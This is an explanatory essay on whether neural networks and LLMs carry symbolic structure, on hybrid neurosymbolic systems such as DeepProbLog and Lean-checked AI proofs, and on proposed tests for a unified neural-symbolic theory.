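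If a network has a different internal state for each input, a sufficiently complicated translation can work out the input from the state and compute the algorithm's variables by itself, so the match reveals nothing about the network. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear translations, in which each variable corresponds to a direction in the space of activity. This restriction is reasonable, but it assumes that networks store information in this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no variable with a causal role in a pretrained LLM is known to have a non-linear code, but that small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such codes.

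This objection applies only weakly to the three studies. Yang and colleagues copied whole activations from one run to another and used no translation, while Li and Webb only added and subtracted averages. DISCOVER learns a translation, but a very constrained one. It is trained to reproduce the network's vectors, not to perform the edits, so the success of the edits is independent evidence.

DISCOVER has two other, narrower problems. The researchers supply the roles, so a good fit shows that those roles are sufficient, not that the network uses exactly those roles. If a network only tracked positions from the left, roles based on positions from both ends would fit it just as well. The family of formulas is also broad enough to include holographic representations and the other main vector symbolic architectures as special cases, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a network uses.

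McCoy and colleagues set a third limit themselves, comparing their work to describing the structure of a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. They do not claim that GPT-OSS multiplies filler vectors by role vectors anywhere, and it is an open question how its layers produce vectors of this form or use them afterwards. Also, a programmer could write a short, perfect program for each of the six tasks, but not for much of what LLMs do, such as holding a conversation.

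### Mechanisms that are not symbolic

That gap between storing a structure and using it matters because there is good evidence that LLMs compute some things in a very unsymbolic way, including arithmetic, the obvious place to look for a rule. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that LLMs add and multiply numbers using a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers, and together they push the model towards the right answer. Switching these neurons off badly damages the model's arithmetic but leaves many of its other abilities mostly intact.

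This is compatible with what DISCOVER found, because GPT-OSS might record exactly which number is in which position and then calculate with a collection of partial tricks. A fully symbolic system would also need to process its expressions by rules that depend on their form. Only the study of Llama3-70B examined how an LLM processes its expressions.

Comparing lengths by a rule can give different results from comparing them by heuristics. To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, a person who follows the rule converts both to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight LLMs on such questions in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. The models were accurate when the two quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close.

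Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer. One predictor used the true difference between the quantities on a logarithmic scale, as a model that converted units would. Another used only two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number favours the first and the unit favours the second. For metric lengths in the smallest model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the true difference explained 69 per cent of the variation in its preferences and the two cues explained 82 per cent. For quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the figures were 2 and 76 per cent. Altering the model's internal activity along the directions for the two cues also changed its answers more effectively than altering it along the directions for the converted quantities.

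The models in this study have 4 to 32 billion weights and had to answer immediately, so larger models that can write out the conversion first may well do better. But the result shows that a network can be right most of the time on a task with a simple symbolic rule without following that rule.

Work on function vectors challenges Yang and colleagues' account more directly. A function vector is the summed output of a few attention heads. Adding it to an LLM's activity makes the model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Yang and colleagues found that the heads responsible for function vectors are largely the same as their symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two measures. If these heads work with abstract variables, the vector for "opposite" should be much the same however the user presents the task.

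In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the function vector for a relation stays the same across question formats. They gave four LLMs seven relations, such as opposites, synonyms and plurals, each as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the function vectors from open and multiple-choice questions had almost nothing in common. The researchers also found attention heads whose output depended on the relation and not on the format, and they call the summed output of these heads a concept vector. The 20 heads that ranked highest for function vectors and the 20 that ranked highest for concept vectors had at most four heads in common.

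Function vectors and concept vectors have different effects when added back into a model. Opiełka and colleagues gave the largest Llama model a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, ending with the word "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the French word for salty. Adding the function vector for opposites extracted from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French questions instead promoted French words for sweet, and the one from multiple-choice questions promoted an opening bracket, the character that began multiple-choice answers. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from.

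LLMs do have abstract representations of such relations, but the heads most responsible for their behaviour encode something closer to "opposite, in a multiple-choice question". Opiełka and colleagues do not know how the two sets of heads are related. The concept heads may recognise the task while the function heads carry it out, or the concept heads may be a backup that the model rarely needs. Yang and colleagues varied the words in their prompts but not the format, so both findings can be correct. If they are, the variables in Llama3-70B would be independent of the words that fill them but would still depend on the prompt's format, whereas x in the grandparent rule is the same variable however the question is worded or formatted.

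Training can also produce networks that solve some problems symbolically and others by copying. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes transformers that learned to solve algebra problems from facts in the prompt. They could often copy an answer from an earlier fact, or from the same fact with its terms reversed. But they also learned to recognise the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, and to rule out answers by cancellation.

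### What the structure is evidence for

McCoy and colleagues read their results as support for Smolensky's position, between implementation and elimination, that networks approximate symbolic systems without fully becoming them. Symbols are more than a loose summary of GPT-OSS's behaviour, because editing roles and fillers changes what the model does. But the edits fail about one time in ten, so the model does not use its internal symbols as a true symbolic system would.

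The failures only weakly support the second half of that argument, because an edit can also fail if DISCOVER estimated a vector slightly wrongly or if the roles the researchers chose did not quite match the network's. McCoy and colleagues have better evidence from the full stops. For sentences with varied grammar, the network they had trained on vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer rebuilt 71 per cent exactly. When they gave it tensor products instead, it rebuilt 96 per cent, although its training had included none. They conclude that the real vectors have the same structure in a blurred form.

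Someone who thinks that networks merely implement symbols could accept these findings, because physical devices are noisy and a network's implementation of a symbolic structure may only be approximate. The dispute therefore depends on whether the deviations from that structure are random. If they depend on the content, like the traces of particular words in the variables of Llama3-70B, a purely symbolic description leaves out something that affects behaviour. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the deviations are useful, because they may help an LLM combine strict structure with the looser regularities of ordinary language, but they leave this to future work.

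Yang and colleagues are closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They see their results as possibly vindicating the claim that human-like thought needs some form of symbol processing, but as evidence against the claim that it has to be innate. The comparison of lengths supports those who want to eliminate symbols, because the rule "convert, then compare" describes the right answers but not the process that produces them, which is how they think of rules in general. Both accounts may be true of the same model on different tasks.

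None of these results answers Fodor and McLaughlin's objection to tensor products, that nothing in a network's design makes it systematic. Li and Webb's experiments support the objection, since the same design produced a symbolic solution with some data and a statistical one with other data. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that connectionists have so far explained systematicity only by building strong constraints into a network. But Li and Webb's results also suggest another explanation. If varied data reliably push very different networks towards variables, minds may be systematic because of what they learn from, and a punctate mind would be one that had learned from too narrow a range of experience. To test this on people, researchers would need to know how varied a child's experience is in the relevant respects, and whether the brain's codes have the same form as the networks'. McCoy and colleagues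 suggest that DISCOVER could be applied to brain recordings, but they have not tried it.

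## Connecting a network to an explicit reasoner

Engineers can connect a network to a program that already has rules and variables instead of waiting for the network to develop its own. Bader and Hitzler call such a pair a hybrid system. In an integrated system, such as the 1994 translation of logic programs, the network does the symbolic work itself. An LLM that has learned to handle variables the way Llama3-70B seems to would also count as integrated, although nobody designed it to be.

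Systems vary a great deal within these two classes. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes a well-known scale of six types, from ordinary neural networks to a complete fusion of neural and symbolic processing. The scale's inventor said that no existing system had reached the last type.

The most important difference between hybrid systems is the feedback the network gets from the reasoner. In a closely coupled system, the reasoner works out how each of the network's outputs should change, and the network learns from that. In a loosely coupled system, the reasoner only accepts or rejects what the network proposes.

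### Errors in long chains

The main reason to add a reasoner is exactness. Suppose a network gets each step of a calculation right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. With 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, the chance is 90 per cent. To get 99 per cent of 100-step calculations right, the network would need 99.99 per cent accuracy on each step.

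Real errors are rarely independent. If a network makes most of its mistakes on a few hard problems, it will get more than 37 per cent of its chains entirely right. It may also detect and correct some mistakes. But the risk of error still grows with the length of the chain. A sound symbolic procedure doesn't have this problem. Apart from bugs and hardware faults, a program that adds whole numbers is as reliable on the thousandth digit as on the first.

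A symbolic procedure needs symbols as input, but a photograph of two handwritten digits contains only pixels. Networks are good at turning pixels into symbols, so a hybrid system can naturally use a network to recognise the digits and a symbolic procedure to reason about them.

### A logic program that reads images

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, present a closely coupled hybrid. They started from a probabilistic logic language, in which each fact has a probability of being true, and let neural networks supply some of the probabilities. Their first example adds two handwritten digits. In the notation of the grandparent rule, the program is:

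- Addition(X, Y, z) ← Digit(X, x), Digit(Y, y), z = x + y

X and Y are images, and a network computes the probability that each shows a given digit. The programmer writes the rule for adding, so the network only has to learn to recognise digits. But the training examples give only the sum of each pair, without labels for the individual images.

To see how a network can learn from sums alone, suppose that each image shows either 0 or 1. The network gives a probability of 0.8 that the first image shows 1, and 0.3 that the second does. There are four ways to read the pair:

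| First image | Second image | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 2 |

The program adds the probabilities of the readings that agree with the rule, so the probability that the sum is 1 is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

Now suppose that the label for this pair is 1, so training should raise the 0.62. If p and q are the two probabilities from the network, the probability of the label and its derivatives are:

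P = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, with ∂P/∂p = 1 − 2q = 0.4 and ∂P/∂q = 1 − 2p = −0.6

Training on this label therefore raises the first probability and lowers the second. If each moves by a tenth of its derivative, they become 0.84 and 0.24, and P rises to 0.68. Back-propagation uses the two derivatives to adjust the network's weights. DeepProbLog computes the derivatives with little extra computation, because it attaches them to every number in the calculation and updates them at each addition and multiplication.

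Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a network that took both images as input and chose one of the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and ended up more accurate. With a small change to the program, it could also add three-digit numbers after training only on single digits, which the other network could not do. Its accuracy was somewhat lower on three-digit numbers because the network's errors compound. If the network classifies 99 per cent of digits correctly, it gets all six digits of two three-digit numbers right only 94 per cent of the time.

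In another test, the program contained a standard sorting procedure, and the network only had to learn when to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of at most six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without a mistake.

DeepProbLog couples a network to a logic program as closely as any hybrid does, but it doesn't merge the theory of networks with the theory of logic. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the network's output as an interface "with both sides treating the other as a black box". The two exchange only probabilities from the network and derivatives from the logic program, and each works as it did before.

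### When the symbols mean something else

A network in such a system can learn the wrong symbols and still get every sum right. Suppose every training pair has the sum 1, so each pair contains a 0 and a 1. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 also gets 1 every time. In the example above, the label pushed the network towards reading the first image as 1 only because the network already leaned that way. If the two probabilities had been 0.3 and 0.8, the same label would have pushed them in the opposite direction. The random starting weights could then determine which symbol stands for which digit.

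Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define it as a solution that fits the training data as well as any solution can, but with concepts other than the intended ones. More training data of the same kind will not remove it. They also showed how to count shortcuts by listing every way of mapping the true concepts to the network's concepts and keeping those that produce the right label for every example. With the digits 0 and 1, there are four mappings. The network can read both digits correctly, swap them, read everything as 0, or read everything as 1. The last two give sums of 0 and 2 instead of 1, so only the correct reading and the swap survive. Adding one pair of 1s with the label 2 would eliminate the swap, which would give 0.

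With more digits, a few sums leave many more possible readings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a training set with only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so a network that reads each image separately can interpret the four digits in 60 ways that give the correct sums, and 59 of them are shortcuts. If the network must also predict the products, 20 and 6, only four interpretations remain. The three wrong ones swap 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both. The 2023 paper examines training on several tasks at once, such as sums and products, as one remedy.

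In driving, the same kind of error could kill people. A car must stop for red lights and pedestrians. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will still make the car stop at all the right moments, so even training data that cover every situation would not expose the error. If engineers reused the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance's rules would let it drive at pedestrians. The car's explanations would also be wrong, because it would report a red light where there was only a pedestrian.

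Shortcuts arise mainly from the rules and the data, so they are not specific to DeepProbLog. The 2023 paper found them in several designs, including some that use the rules only as a penalty during training. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that the labels on a network's nodes mean something only to the human reader. Their complaint also applies to the symbols that the network passes to the logic program in these systems, because the programmer chooses a name such as "pedestrian" but training determines what the network uses it for.

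It can be hard even to tell whether a set of rules allows shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that the question is coNP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly in every case. They also wrote a program that finds shortcuts and adds rules until only the intended reading is left. In one of their examples, a network has to read the digits 0 to 3, given only that the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, as do the images of 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one readings fit these sums, but labelling one image from each pair leaves only the correct one.

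Labelling concepts directly is the most obvious remedy, but it gives up some of the advantage of learning from sums alone. Marconato and colleagues regard the search for effective remedies that need few labels as an open problem. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) mentions another option, which is to start from a large pretrained model that already associates images with words such as "pedestrian". This reduces the need for labels, but the system may inherit the pretrained model's mistakes about what words mean.

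Someone also has to write the rules. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, had LLMs translate plain-language descriptions into logical formulas. The formulas often resembled those of human experts, and systems that used them could make good predictions. But a wrong rule can do more damage in a system that strictly enforces its rules than in an ordinary network, because if the rule excludes a correct answer, the system gives that answer a probability of zero.

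### What exact inference costs

The second main difficulty is computation. DeepProbLog's table for two images with two possible digits each has four rows. For two 15-digit numbers, the network has to read 30 images with ten possible digits each, which makes 10³⁰ possible readings, too many terms to add up one by one.

Sometimes the structure of a problem makes this unnecessary. A program can add the numbers column by column and keep only the probability of carrying a 1. Each column then has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, so 15 columns have 3,000. DeepProbLog can make similar savings by compiling the logical formula for a question into a diagram that reuses repeated parts. Evaluating a small diagram is fast, but for some formulas the diagram grows exponentially. In the sorting test, training took 11 seconds for lists of two numbers and 245 seconds for lists of six.

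No compilation method is likely to be fast for every formula, because exact probabilistic inference is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. If each of n statements independently has a probability of ½, all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false are equally likely, so the probability that a formula is true, multiplied by 2ⁿ, is the number of combinations that make it true. For example, "x or y" has a probability of ¾, and ¾ × 4 = 3 combinations make it true. A method that computed such probabilities quickly could therefore be used to count solutions quickly, and so to determine whether a formula has any.

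Marra and colleagues describe several kinds of approximation that avoid the full sum:

- **Bounds.** A program can examine some of the possible readings and work out how much the rest could matter. In the example with two images, the readings (1, 0) and (1, 1) have probabilities of 0.56 and 0.24. The first agrees with a sum of 1 and the second doesn't, so the probability of that sum must lie between 0.56 and 0.76. This is enough to make 1 the most likely sum without looking at the other two readings.
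- **Sampling.** The program draws some readings at random and gives each a suitable weight.
- **Learned inference.** Engineers train a second network to predict the result of the calculation. It answers quickly, but they have to test how accurate it is on the task at hand.
- **Local calculations.** The program replaces one calculation over all the variables with many small ones that each look at a single variable given the others. Researchers have trained models for protein design in this way on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids.

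Approximation can weaken the guarantees that made the symbolic component attractive. In the protein work, the researchers used approximations only for training and kept an exact solver for prediction. Marra and colleagues reject the general claim that neurosymbolic methods cannot scale, because the computation required depends on the problem and the accuracy it demands.

There is still little evidence from real applications. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 172 papers on language and vision published at leading conferences between 2017 and 2024. They noticed that researchers often tested new methods on synthetic data and toy tasks designed to suit the method. In 2007, Bader and colleagues had made a similar complaint about toy applications.

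### A network proposes and a checker decides

Loosely coupled systems avoid both problems in their usual form. The reasoner checks one proposal at a time, so it doesn't have to add up every possibility. It also doesn't rely on a network for the meaning of its symbols if people have already defined them formally, and mathematics is the best case of this.

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions and from what the proof has already established. Suppose a network is trying to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. If it writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, Lean will accept 2(m + n) as their sum but reject 2mn.

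Such a checker keeps wrong steps out of the finished proof, although it doesn't make the network more reliable. A network that gets 90 per cent of its steps right will get a 100-step argument entirely right about once in 38,000 attempts. If a checker examines each step and the network tries again after every rejection, the network needs about 111 proposed steps on average to complete the argument.

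The network chooses which steps to try. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it is useful. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 50 permissible moves at each. A program that tried everything would have to search 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, sequences. If the network's top three suggestions always included the right move, about 3.5 billion sequences would remain, which a computer can search. In Newell and Simon's terms, the network generates candidates and a symbolic system tests them.

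In rough outline, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof represents proofs in Lean and uses a network to guide a search that tries many continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. It was part of the effort that reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists among its milestones. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) calls this a tight integration because the network works directly on the structure of the proof. But it is loose in the sense used here, since the checker returns verdicts, not derivatives. Those verdicts can also serve as training data, so the network gets better at proposing steps that the checker accepts.

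### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous product of such a division of labour is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The hypothesis implies a tight limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Alpöge found it with the company's LLM, Claude.

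Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released a four-page note and no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to check by reading. Even if each line independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, the chance that the whole proof was correct would be e⁻¹⁷, or about 1 in 24 million. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

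Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems that most Lean users build on. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out four questions for AI-written Lean proofs eight days before the announcement. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes how the checkers answered them:

1. **Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?** Alpöge proved the version already in Mathlib, which specialists had examined many times. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof.
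2. **Does all the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that it did, on machines with about 100 gigabytes of memory, and the proof files they exported were identical.
3. **Did anyone change a definition or add an assumption somewhere in the code?** Members of the community restated the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
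4. **Could Lean itself have a bug?** The official kernel has had errors in the past. The checkers therefore exported the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran it through several kernels that different people had written. One took just under 28 minutes and another a little over three.

Only the first question needed human judgement about meaning. It concerns the same weakness as reasoning shortcuts, because Lean would also have accepted a valid proof of a wrongly stated hypothesis. People can check a Lean statement by reading it and following each term back to its definition, but nobody can look up what a network's "pedestrian" output represents.

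Lean verified the proof, while Alpöge and Claude came up with the ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting with an easier case and then moving to one where two ideas seemed likely to combine. Alpöge says Claude made an essential suggestion in the last part of the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

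On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof, though certified, still lacked a complete explanation for human readers. A 76,000-line version appeared the same day, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so most of the original was not essential to the argument.

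Other mathematicians also rely on the checker to decide what they can publish. In September, OpenAI wrote its results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, entirely in Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster published three related results with Lean proofs but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

### Progress without a unified theory

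Hitzler and Kühnberger believed that significant progress towards AGI requires unifying neural and symbolic approaches in both theories and computational models. Claude and Lean together settled a problem that had been open for 167 years, though they are not unified in either sense. Lean's kernel would check a proof the same way if a person had written it, and its designers needed no theory of neural networks. Claude's developers trained it without a theory of how networks carry out logic.

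A defender of the 2009 conclusion could object that a theorem prover is a special-purpose tool, the kind of tool Hitzler and Kühnberger wanted AI to move beyond. This objection has some force against AlphaProof but is much weaker against the Riemann proof, because Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for writing, programming and conversation.

A better reply is that the hybrid doesn't explain how the network finds its lemmas. Lean can show that a lemma is true, but not how the network came up with it, and Chiatti and colleagues point out that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma. If people's ability to reason lies mostly in finding good steps, then adding a checker leaves open how neurons and symbols are related, because the network still finds the steps. The variables that researchers found in Llama3-70B suggest that part of the answer may be symbolic.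 If so, training could have produced some of the unification that Hitzler and Kühnberger asked for, without a theory to guide it.

This is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that progress requires one. Engineers made the progress first, and it still hasn't been explained.

The case for a theory is stronger in tasks where nobody can write a checker. A program can verify that a driving plan obeys the rule about pedestrians, but it relies on the network to detect whether a pedestrian is present. Marra and colleagues note that the guarantees of such safety layers depend on assumptions about perception. If the network misses a pedestrian, rejecting bad plans and trying again does not help, because the checker cannot detect the error. Knowing how a network forms its symbols, and when they go wrong, could make the system safer as well as easier to understand.

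## What a unified account would have to achieve

A neural network and a proof checker can work together without a shared theory of networks and logic, so anyone who still wants such a theory should be able to say what it would add. Hitzler and Kühnberger never specified what would count as success. One way to make the demand for a unified theory testable is to split it into separate requirements and name, for each, a result that would show the theory had failed to meet it.

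*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) proposes five tests of whether a network is compositional, because the usual definition excludes almost nothing. That definition requires only that the meaning of a whole depend on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, and a system that treats every expression as a single part satisfies it trivially. The tests check whether a network recombines known parts, handles longer inputs than it trained on, gives the same answer when a synonym replaces a word, works out small parts before large ones, and prefers rules to exceptions while it learns.

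The table does the same for unification:

| Requirement | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Represent structures of any depth with finite resources | Keep the weights and rules fixed, add working memory, and present deeper structures | The limit stays where training left it |
| Apply rules to unfamiliar symbols | Introduce a new symbol and use it in every position | Success depends on the symbol or its position |
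| Learn new symbols and rules from data | Give examples of a kind of rule the system has never met | The system applies a familiar rule instead |
| Keep symbols tied to their intended meaning | Reuse the symbols in a task with different rules | The symbols turn out to stand for something else |
| Let people read and correct what the system learned | Have a person change one rule | The behaviour doesn't follow the change, or unrelated behaviour changes too |
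| Give guarantees where it claims them | Search for a case that meets the stated assumptions | One such case breaks the guarantee |
| Explain why training yields symbolic structure | Predict from the data and the design whether a new network will develop variables | The prediction is no better than a guess |
| Agree with what is known of brains | Compare its speed, errors and training data with people's, and its internal states with brain recordings | It needs more steps, neurons or experience than people have |

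No physical system can handle unlimited depth, but a person with a pencil comes close, because the same few rules work for any number of nested brackets. Only the amount of paper needed grows, and it grows slowly. An expression with ten full levels of brackets contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 numbers, but someone who finishes each bracket as early as possible never has to remember more than 11 at once.

A network fails this requirement if its limit comes from the examples it was trained on. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained Lake and Baroni's network, which had never been trained on answers longer than eight circles. When the correct answer was longer and the network had the first eight circles right, it stopped there with a probability of at least 98 per cent.

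The same study gives a reason to distinguish unfamiliar symbols from unfamiliar rules. Adding more colour words did not lower the network's accuracy, but the network failed on kinds of rule missing from its training.

We also have to test separately whether a system gives its symbols the correct meanings. Marra and colleagues imagine a network that reads three handwritten digits and is taught only that the first two must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. Even a system that reads its symbols correctly may be unable to combine them in new ways. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026) reports that learning what the symbols refer to was necessary for handling new combinations but not sufficient. The best model was also trained explicitly to reason.

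A hybrid system could in principle meet every requirement except the last two. A network could supply the symbols, a program could handle depth and unfamiliar names, and people could read and edit the program. Guarantees would be the hardest of these to provide, since Marra and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine when guarantees about the components extend to the whole system. The last two requirements, explaining training and agreeing with brains, apply to a theory, so connecting more components will not satisfy them. They are essential for someone who wants to know how neurons produce reasoning, but an engineer who only wants a capable machine can drop both, and then no remaining requirement in the table makes unification necessary.

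### What the published agendas leave out

In 2009, Hitzler and Kühnberger proposed pushing existing neural-symbolic systems to their limits and making them work in cognitive applications. They also suggested including psychologists' findings about human thinking that standard logic does not cover, and trying networks closer to neuroscience. They wanted to borrow ideas from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time, and from organic computing, which studies computers that organise themselves. This agenda gives more weight to the brain than later agendas do. However, it leaves out guarantees, readable knowledge and the meaning of symbols, and it lists places to look for ideas without saying what a successful idea would accomplish.

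After a seminar on the field, d'Avila Garcez, Besold and colleagues (2015), in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning: Contributions and Challenges*, named three challenges: how networks learn structure, how they learn general forms of symbolic rules, and how people can extract knowledge from large networks. They also asked how distributed brain activity gives rise to language and logic, and thought that new ways of analysing brain scans could test the answers. Their measures of success were accuracy, efficiency and "knowledge readability". Readability matters because a system can be accurate without anyone being able to correct it, but they gave no way to measure it. They wanted reasoning to be sound, but did not discuss how a guarantee of soundness could survive further training.

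The 2017 survey by Besold and colleagues repeats the 2009 argument almost word for word but replaces "unification" with "reconciliation", a weaker word that also fits hybrid systems. The survey lists eleven research issues, including a proof theory for neural networks and an explanation of why neural and symbolic methods behave so differently in applications if they can compute the same things. It sets aside direct modelling of the brain as "not productive given the current state of the art". It also adds the requirement that integrated systems prove better in practice than purely symbolic and purely neural ones, which they could fail to do. The issue about extracting rules refers to networks with thousands of neurons, whereas LLMs have billions of weights.

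The newest agenda is RAIL, which Chiatti and colleagues published in August 2026. The letters stand for four scales on which they place AI systems:

- **Reasoning** runs from implicit pattern-matching to formal logic.
- **Assurances** run from none, so that people have to test the system from outside, to requirements that the design itself enforces.
- **Interfacing** runs from vectors that nobody can read to symbols with exact definitions.
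- **Learning** covers systems that only use supplied knowledge, systems that learn only from data, and systems that revise their own symbolic knowledge as they learn.

Suppose a company wants to predict missing facts in a database of drugs and genes. One method turns each item into a vector and uses the distances between vectors to judge which facts are likely, but its reasoning is implicit and hard to inspect. Another learns explicit rules that people can read and apply. Neither guarantees correct predictions, but a program could check either method's predictions and remove any that break the database's constraints.

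RAIL helps engineers see what they give up when they choose one design over another. It is too permissive as a test of unification, because every system fits somewhere on its scales and so none can fail. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment is only qualitative and still needs criteria, definitions and metrics. They place the emergent reasoning of LLMs at one end of a scale without asking how it emerges, a question that was one of the main puzzles in 2009. The principles also don't cover brains.

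Chiatti and colleagues' account of industry weakens the claim that progress requires unification. Companies surround their networks with hand-written code that enforces business rules, and they release products without formal neurosymbolic methods. Chiatti and colleagues expect better theory to make such systems less brittle, which is an argument that unification would be useful rather than necessary.

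### A test with nested expressions

A single task can cover several of the requirements at once if its designer rules out shortcuts. For example, the task could be to evaluate expressions made of digits, brackets and invented operators. If a ★ b means "three times a, plus b, keeping only the last digit", then (2 ★ 4) ★ 5 is 5, because 2 ★ 4 gives 0 and 0 ★ 5 gives 5. But 2 ★ (4 ★ 5) is 3, so a system that ignores the brackets will get at least one of them wrong.

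A formula like this still allows a shortcut. The answer to (a ★ b) ★ c is always the last digit of 9a + 3b + c, so a network could weight the digits by position without evaluating any bracket. Familiar arithmetic is a worse test, because the product of eight random digits ends in 0 about 83 per cent of the time and a system that always guessed 0 would score well.

Random tables avoid both problems. Each operator is a 10-by-10 table in which every digit appears once in each row and once in each column, and the prompt includes the table. All ten answers are then equally likely, and one wrong intermediate result always makes the final answer wrong. There are about 10³⁷ such tables, so a newly drawn one has almost certainly never appeared in any model's training data, and the test can be used on LLMs whose training data are secret.

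The designer must also separate depth from length. Seven operations can form a balanced expression three levels deep or a chain seven levels deep. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) reports that transformers' accuracy on logical expressions fell much more consistently with depth than with length. A network trained from scratch might therefore see only the top left cell of this grid:

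| | Up to 6 levels | 7 to 24 levels |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 31 operations** | Training range | Deeper only |
| **32 to 63 operations** | Longer only | Deeper and longer |

Each cell needs three kinds of operator: a familiar table under a new name, a new table, and a new kind of operator, such as one that combines three digits. The system should also answer each bracket separately, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a wrong answer came from misreading a table or from failing to combine the results. Willkomm and colleagues found that their transformer could answer both parts of a two-rule chain correctly and still fail on the whole chain.

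Simple methods should also be tried on the test, in case it is easier than it looks. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned chains of two operators, with one of the 49 possible pairs held back. It beat three simple methods on every pair tested. Two of them got nothing right, and the third got at most 18.2 per cent. This is good evidence that a plain network can recombine known operators, though only at a depth of two.

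Error per operation is a better measure than raw accuracy, because even a reliable system is more likely to get longer problems wrong. If a system gets a share A of problems with n operations right, its accuracy per operation is roughly A^(1/n). Scores of 97 per cent on 31-operation problems and 94 per cent on 60-operation problems both imply about one error in a thousand operations. A system that has learned the rule should have the same error rate in all four cells of the grid. If it has learned only its training range, its error rate should jump outside that range.

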